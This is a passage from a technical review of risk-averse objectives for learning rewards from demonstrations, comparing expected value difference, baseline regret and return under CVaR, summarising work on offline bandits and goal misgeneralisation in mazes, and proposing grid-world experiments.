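where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $h_{\max}$ measures the initial uncertainty. For 100 states, four actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this comes to about 1.5 trillion. The theorem shows that learning doesn't get stuck, but nobody could use the number to plan how many questions to ask. The proof and the experiments also assume that the robot knows $\beta$ exactly and that the expert really follows the softmax, so they offer no protection against the error in the noisy-demonstration test.

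### Optimising regret in offline bandits

The clearest comparison of EVD with the return objective comes from a simpler problem, the offline bandit, in which an agent chooses once among several actions using a fixed record of earlier choices and their rewards. In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) assume a normal posterior over the reward parameters and try to minimise the VaR of EVD, which here is the regret against the best action.

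The usual method for this problem chooses the action with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average reward minus $p$ standard deviations. For a normal posterior and a suitable $p$, this is the return objective with VaR, at least when the agent picks a single action. Petrik and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to reduce regret, because an uncertain action may also turn out to be very good.

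In the paper's example, one action has a known reward of 0, and the reward of every other action has an average of $p$ and a standard deviation of 1. The lower bounds on the rewards are all 0, and the method breaks the tie in favour of the known action. With ten actions and a confidence level of 90%, $p$ would be about 10.7 for an earlier algorithm called FlatOPO, so it would pass up nine actions that are 10.7 points better on average. By the paper's formulas, the 0.9-VaR of its regret is at least 12.7, compared with at most 4.3 for a greedy method that picks the action with the highest average.

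Much of this difference comes from FlatOPO's extreme caution. Maximising the 10th percentile of the reward requires a $p$ of only 1.28. The 0.9-VaR of regret is then about 3.5 for the known action and 2.9 for one of the uncertain actions. The return objective still does worse on regret, but by less than a factor of three.

Minimising the VaR of regret exactly is hard, so Petrik and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it. Their algorithm, BRMOB, bounds the policy's loss against each of the $k$ actions at a confidence level of $1 - \delta/k$ and takes the largest bound. This is the same argument as for the ten rival policies. For a normal posterior, the bound is a convex function of the policy, so a standard solver can minimise it, even over randomised policies. A second bound depends on the number of features and works better when there are very many actions.

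In tests on artificial problems with between 5 and 100 actions, averaged over 100 runs, BRMOB had clearly lower regret than the other methods, especially when there was little data. Problems with far more actions than features were harder for it. The greedy method also beat FlatOPO at every value of $p$ tested.

The score in these tests was the VaR of EVD under the posterior, which BRMOB is designed to reduce. The results are good evidence that optimising the return is a poor way to get low EVD, but they don't show that low EVD is the better goal. Petrik and colleagues say that people may prefer the return objective in some settings, and describe it as regret with respect to 0. That description fits a bandit well, because the agent has seen actual rewards and knows where zero is. None of the tests used a demonstrator's return as the reference.

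### Learning the wrong goal from rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests regret against the optimum under a different kind of uncertainty. The agent receives the correct reward during training but doesn't know which situations it will face later. In one task, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to run to the corner rather than to the cheese. This is goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

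Standard training maximises the average return over random mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can fail when mazes that separate the two goals are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and training gets within 0.01 of the best average return. A mouse that always runs to the corner can then count as fully trained. Minimax regret training instead uses an adversary to choose the mazes where the mouse loses most compared with the best policy for each maze. If this training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result, the mouse's expected regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under any later mixture of mazes.

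The theorem gives a weaker guarantee when the reward is uncertain, because its proof relies on the mouse seeing which maze it is in. With that information, one policy can be optimal in every maze, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A robot that doesn't know which reward applies may have no policy that is optimal under every reward. The best mixture of policies A and B still had an EVD of 1.56 under both rewards, so getting within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum would only guarantee an EVD of at most $1.56 + \varepsilon$.

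The experiments used three tasks: cheese in a corner, cheese that is usually on a dish, and a maze with keys and chests. In the third, chests are normally plentiful and keys scarce, so a mouse may learn to collect keys for their own sake. Standard training needed informative mazes to be about 10% of the total in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The best of them, which edited difficult mazes to make similar ones and was given the exact optimal return, performed well in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

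The same method did worse than standard training in the keys task when it had to estimate the optimal return. Its estimate for each maze was the highest return the mouse had ever achieved there. When keys are plentiful and chests scarce, a mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low and the adversary failed to pick out the mazes that mattered. This is a practical weakness of EVD whenever a program can't compute the optimal return. Comparing against a demonstrator's return avoids this problem if someone has demonstrated the task, but the study had no demonstrator.

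It did test the return objective, with an adversary that chooses the mazes where the mouse's return is lowest. Some mazes are impossible to solve, and the adversary can always choose those. The mouse then gets no reward whatever it does, so training gives it no incentive to improve in other mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that the resulting policies weren't capable in any mazes. Policy A showed the same weakness on a small scale, since it was best only under the reward where every return was low.

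Minimax regret has a milder version of this problem. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent has reached the lowest possible maximum regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where no further improvement is possible. Learning stops, even if the agent could still do better on other levels. Their refinement keeps improving the policy on those other levels without raising the maximum regret. The same problem arises when the reward is uncertain. A policy with EVDs of 5, 4 and 4 under three rewards has the same maximum as one with 5, 0 and 0, although the second is clearly preferable. Giving some weight to the average, as BROIL does, would favor the second.

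Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes too, and acknowledge that in practice it may not be. If a designer had forgotten to reward the cheese when it wasn't in the corner, a mouse that ran to the corner would have zero regret in those mazes, so the adversary would have no reason to pick them.

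## Proofs and experiments that would decide between the measures

Researchers have compared EVD with the return objective in offline bandits, and baseline regret with the return objective in BROIL's grid. A brief search of preprints from 2021 to 2026 found no study that optimised the CVaR or VaR of EVD alongside both baseline regret and the return objective. Brown's question therefore seems to be open, though a wider search might find such a study.

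The closest match is Petrik and colleagues' work on offline bandits, which had no demonstrator. One of their comparison methods drew 4,000 rewards from the posterior and picked the single action with the lowest value at risk (VaR) of the expected value difference (EVD).

*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) defines worst-case value, worst-case gain over a baseline and minimax regret side by side. However, it studies data from an unrepresentative sample, and its objectives guard against the worst case instead of the tail of a posterior. In control theory, *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) compares a fixed reference with one that changes with the true model. The controller designed for the changing reference did better, especially when the model was far from its nominal value. But the score was regret against the changing reference, so the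 result doesn't show which reference people should want.

### When the objectives must agree

Subtracting a reference can't affect which policy is chosen if the reference is the same in every case that CVaR averages over. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) relies on this. Its CVaR covers the random outcomes of a policy under one reward, so subtracting the reward of a fixed trajectory shifts every policy's CVaR equally. Over a posterior, the reference return changes with the reward, and the argument works only if two references differ by a constant, which for EVD and baseline regret means $S_\alpha = 0$.

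This condition is sufficient but not necessary. An exact condition follows from the minimax theorem, because the average loss is linear both in the visitation frequencies and in the adversary's probabilities $q$. A policy minimises CVaR if and only if some permitted $q$ meets two requirements:

- no other policy has a higher average return under $q$;
- no other permitted $q$ gives this policy a higher average loss.

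The reference appears only in the second requirement. In the example with policies A and B at $\alpha = 0.9$, the probabilities 2/9 and 7/9 meet the first requirement for every mixture, since A and B then both average 5. The second requirement, that the two losses be equal, is met at $x = 7/9$ for EVD and $x = 4/9$ for baseline regret, so the objectives lead to different policies even though the adversary uses the same probabilities against both.

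An engineer can check this condition only after finding a policy. A more useful theorem would predict agreement from the demonstrations. It could start from the softmax, which gives an action that loses $\Delta$ a probability of at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. If $T(R)$ is the total loss from all the demonstrated actions under reward $R$, then

$$P(T(R) \ge t \mid D) \le \frac{e^{-\beta t}}{P(D)}$$

where $P(D)$ is the probability of the demonstrations averaged over the prior. When $P(D)$ is not too small, this limits the demonstrator's gap in the states that the demonstrations cover. It gives no limit for the other states, so the theorem would also need an assumption about coverage, or about how much the features of visited states reveal about unvisited ones.

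### Bounds that survive a wrong posterior

A bound can't protect against every possible error in the posterior and still be useful. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that minimax regret over all beliefs equals minimax regret over individual decision processes, because the worst belief puts all its probability on one process. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that without a way to learn about the true reward, every policy loses at least half its value in the worst case. For example, if a reward and its negative are both possible, a policy that loses 30% of the difference in value between the best and worst policies under one reward loses 70% under the other.

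The theorem therefore has to limit how wrong the posterior can be. One way is to use the limit on CVaR's adversary. If the correct posterior makes no reward more than 20 times as probable as the assumed one does, the 0.95-CVaR is an upper bound on the average loss under the correct posterior. If that factor is at most 5, the loss is no greater than the 0.99-VaR with at least 95% probability.

An error in $\beta$ can easily have a larger effect than these factors. Raising $\beta$ from 10 to 50 makes a single mistake that lost 0.5 count against the true reward by an extra factor of $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million.

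Brown suggests inferring $\beta$ together with the reward, as Bobu and colleagues had proposed in 2018. This would give a usable guarantee. If the combined posterior gives the correct $\beta$ a probability of $w$, then

$$P(\text{loss} > z \mid D, \beta_{\text{true}}) \le \frac{P(\text{loss} > z \mid D)}{w}$$

With $w = 0.2$, a 0.99-VaR from the combined posterior holds at the 95% level under the correct $\beta$. The inequality holds for all three measures, but it doesn't cover Brown and Niekum's noisy demonstrator because no single $\beta$ describes her behavior. A theorem for real demonstrators would need to allow more kinds of mistakes than the softmax does.

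For missing features, part of the theorem is simple. If the missing term changes the reward of any state by at most $h$, the loss computed from the model can be too low by up to $h/(1-\gamma)$ under the return objective, and by up to $2h/(1-\gamma)$ under EVD or baseline regret. With $h = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, these bounds are 0.2 and 0.4. The bound for baseline regret shrinks if the robot behaves like the demonstrator, falling to 0.04 if they differ for only 10% of their discounted time. The bound for EVD doesn't shrink in this way because the true optimal policy may visit any states. It is harder to bound how far the missing feature distorts the posterior.

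### Bounds for a policy chosen on the same samples

To cover every deterministic policy in a 9 by 9 grid, the earlier correction needed about 2,250 samples. A known result on convex programs with randomly sampled constraints does much better when the robot may mix policies. Consider the program that minimises the largest loss over $N$ sampled rewards. With $d$ features it really has only $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ feature counts and the bound. The probability that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the posterior violates the resulting bound is at most

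$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

With eight features and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, about 286 samples bring this below 5%, compared with 59 for a policy fixed in advance. The reference values are constants in the program, so EVD, baseline regret and the return objective all need the same number of samples, and sample size is no reason to prefer one of them.

The result assumes independent samples and a program that minimises the worst sampled loss, but BROIL minimises CVaR over correlated samples from a Markov chain. Brown and colleagues note that replacing a distribution with samples has known finite-sample properties in general, but they don't derive the bound for BROIL that an engineer would need. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a lower bound on a different quantity, the reward lost over many episodes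 while an agent is still learning.

### Adding EVD to the two published tasks

The easiest experiment is to rerun BROIL's two tasks with the linear program for EVD. In the machine-replacement task, baseline regret also requires a reference policy. This could be the factory's existing routine, such as replacing parts only in the oldest state.

For the red and white grid, the researchers should compute $S_\alpha$ before optimising and compare the policies at every value of $\lambda$. They should also repeat the test at a high $\beta$, where the three objectives may differ less. Brown and colleagues report that the return version departed from the demonstration in one state at $\beta = 10$, but matched all the demonstrator's actions when $\beta$ was large.

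Since neither task has a true reward, the reruns would show whether EVD selects a different policy, but not whether that policy is better.

### Random worlds with known rewards

Researchers could test which bounds hold by reusing Brown and Niekum's 9 by 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain and varying five things.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Softmax with $\beta = 100$; softmax with $\beta = 10$; one who ignores one kind of terrain |
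| $\beta$ assumed by the robot | 1; 10; 100 |
| Features the robot knows | All eight; seven of the eight |
| Normalisation | Absolute weights add up to 1; squared weights add up to 1; loss as a share of the distance between the best and worst policies |
| Starting cells demonstrated | One of nine; all nine |

The table should include normalisation because Brown and Niekum used the first rule and BROIL used the second. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaced a ratio of returns with a difference because some of its rewards were negative. Dividing by the distance between the best and worst policies also avoids the problem with negative rewards, much as normalised EVD does.

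In each world, the program would use the same reward samples to choose one policy for each objective. It would then use fresh samples to bound all three losses for every policy. Comparing each bound with the loss under the true reward would show whether the bound held and how far above the true loss it was. The program should record separate computing times for sampling rewards, finding optimal returns and solving the linear program.

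The score also has to include something other than the three measures, or each objective will tend to win on its own measure. One kind of terrain could be a hazard, and harm could mean entering it within the first 100 steps. The prior and the true rewards would both give the hazard a negative weight, but its size would be unknown to the robot. Brown's dissertation has a precedent for a physical score. A robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table, and the loss was the distance from the right position. In simulation, the 0.95-VaR bound stayed above the actual worst error and became tighter with more demonstrations.

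The researchers should report the median and the worst worlds as well as the average over worlds, which could hide the important cases. Petrik and colleagues say minimising baseline regret may outperform ordinary robust optimisation by an arbitrarily large margin, so a few worlds could dominate the average. The researchers might also repeat part of the experiment without mixed policies. Lutz and colleagues found that sets of deterministic policies reached very low regret on their benchmarks, but they could choose a policy from the set after learning which environment was real.

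The table has 108 combinations. With 590 worlds for each combination and 10,000 sampler steps per world, the program would have to solve about 640 million small decision processes. At a millisecond each, that would take about a week on one processor core.

### Why 200 worlds are too few

Suppose one measure's bound holds in 95% of worlds and another's in 98%. To detect this difference with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level and separate worlds for each measure, the number of worlds per measure is

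$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.95$, $p_2 = 0.98$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.965. This comes to about 590. With the 200 worlds of Brown and Niekum's study, the test would detect the difference only about 37% of the time. Even their 98% accuracy is less precise than it looks. If it means 196 worlds out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95.0% to 99.5%.

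Testing every measure on the same worlds can reduce the number of worlds needed. About 260 are enough if the better bound fails only in worlds where the other one also fails, but sharing worlds doesn't reduce the number if the failures are unrelated. Comparing all three measures with each other requires a stricter test, which raises the number needed without shared worlds to about 785.

The fair way to compare the bounds is by how tight they are when they hold equally often, since raising any bound can make it hold more often.

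### The predicted result

EVD and baseline regret should select increasingly different policies as the demonstrator's gap varies more across the posterior. Different demonstrators would also change the posterior, so a clean test has to hold the posterior fixed and change only the reference values. Let $G_i$ be the demonstrator's gap under sampled reward $i$ and $\bar G$ its average. The program can minimise CVaR with the reference values

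$$b_i = V^*_{R_i} - \left((1-t)\,\bar G + t\,G_i\right)$$

At $t = 0$ the gap is constant and the program must choose an EVD-optimal policy, which provides a check on the code. At $t = 1$ the program minimises baseline regret against the actual demonstrator. The average gap does not change with $t$, but its variation is $t$ times $S_\alpha$.

In the A and B example, the robot follows B with probability $(7 - 3t)/9$. Its largest EVD exceeds the minimum by $7t/3$, within the proven limit of $3t$. In random worlds the excess may not rise so steadily. If it exceeded $t\,S_\alpha$, the program would contain a mistake, because the limit is a theorem.

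The prediction would fail if, in most worlds with a large $S_\alpha$, the excess stayed near zero as $t$ increased. It would also fail if the average gap predicted disagreement between the original objectives at least as well as $S_\alpha$ did. If the policies differed as predicted but had similar true losses and entered the hazard equally often, the choice between EVD and baseline regret would make little practical difference, at least in these grids.

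In the runs where the assumed $\beta$ is too high, the two objectives should agree more even though their bounds fail more often.

### What small worlds can't show

In a small grid, a program can find the optimal return exactly. For a large language model, developers can only estimate it, for instance by generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest learned reward. If the rewards of a model's responses follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 responses is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. Generating 1,000 responses instead of 16 would therefore nearly double the estimated EVD of an average response, and both estimates would be too low if a better response existed. Generating more responses also makes it more likely that the learned reward of the best-scoring response is inaccurate.

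An upper limit on the optimal return would make the EVD bound safe again. But if the only known limit is a constant, such as the maximum reward, the reference value is the same under every candidate reward, so minimising the bound is the same as optimising the return. Baseline regret doesn't require a search for the best response, though developers still have to estimate the reference model's average reward.

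Experiments in small worlds could measure part of this problem. The program could estimate each optimal return from a limited search, as developers of a large model would have to, and then compare the resulting EVD bound with the exact one. Errors of this kind already mattered in the maze experiments.

The grid experiments also draw the true reward from a known distribution. The preferences of people judging a language model's answers may not match any reward in the model's posterior, and running more random grids cannot show how often that happens. Researchers would have to test the bounds against judgements and harms measured independently of the model's predictions.
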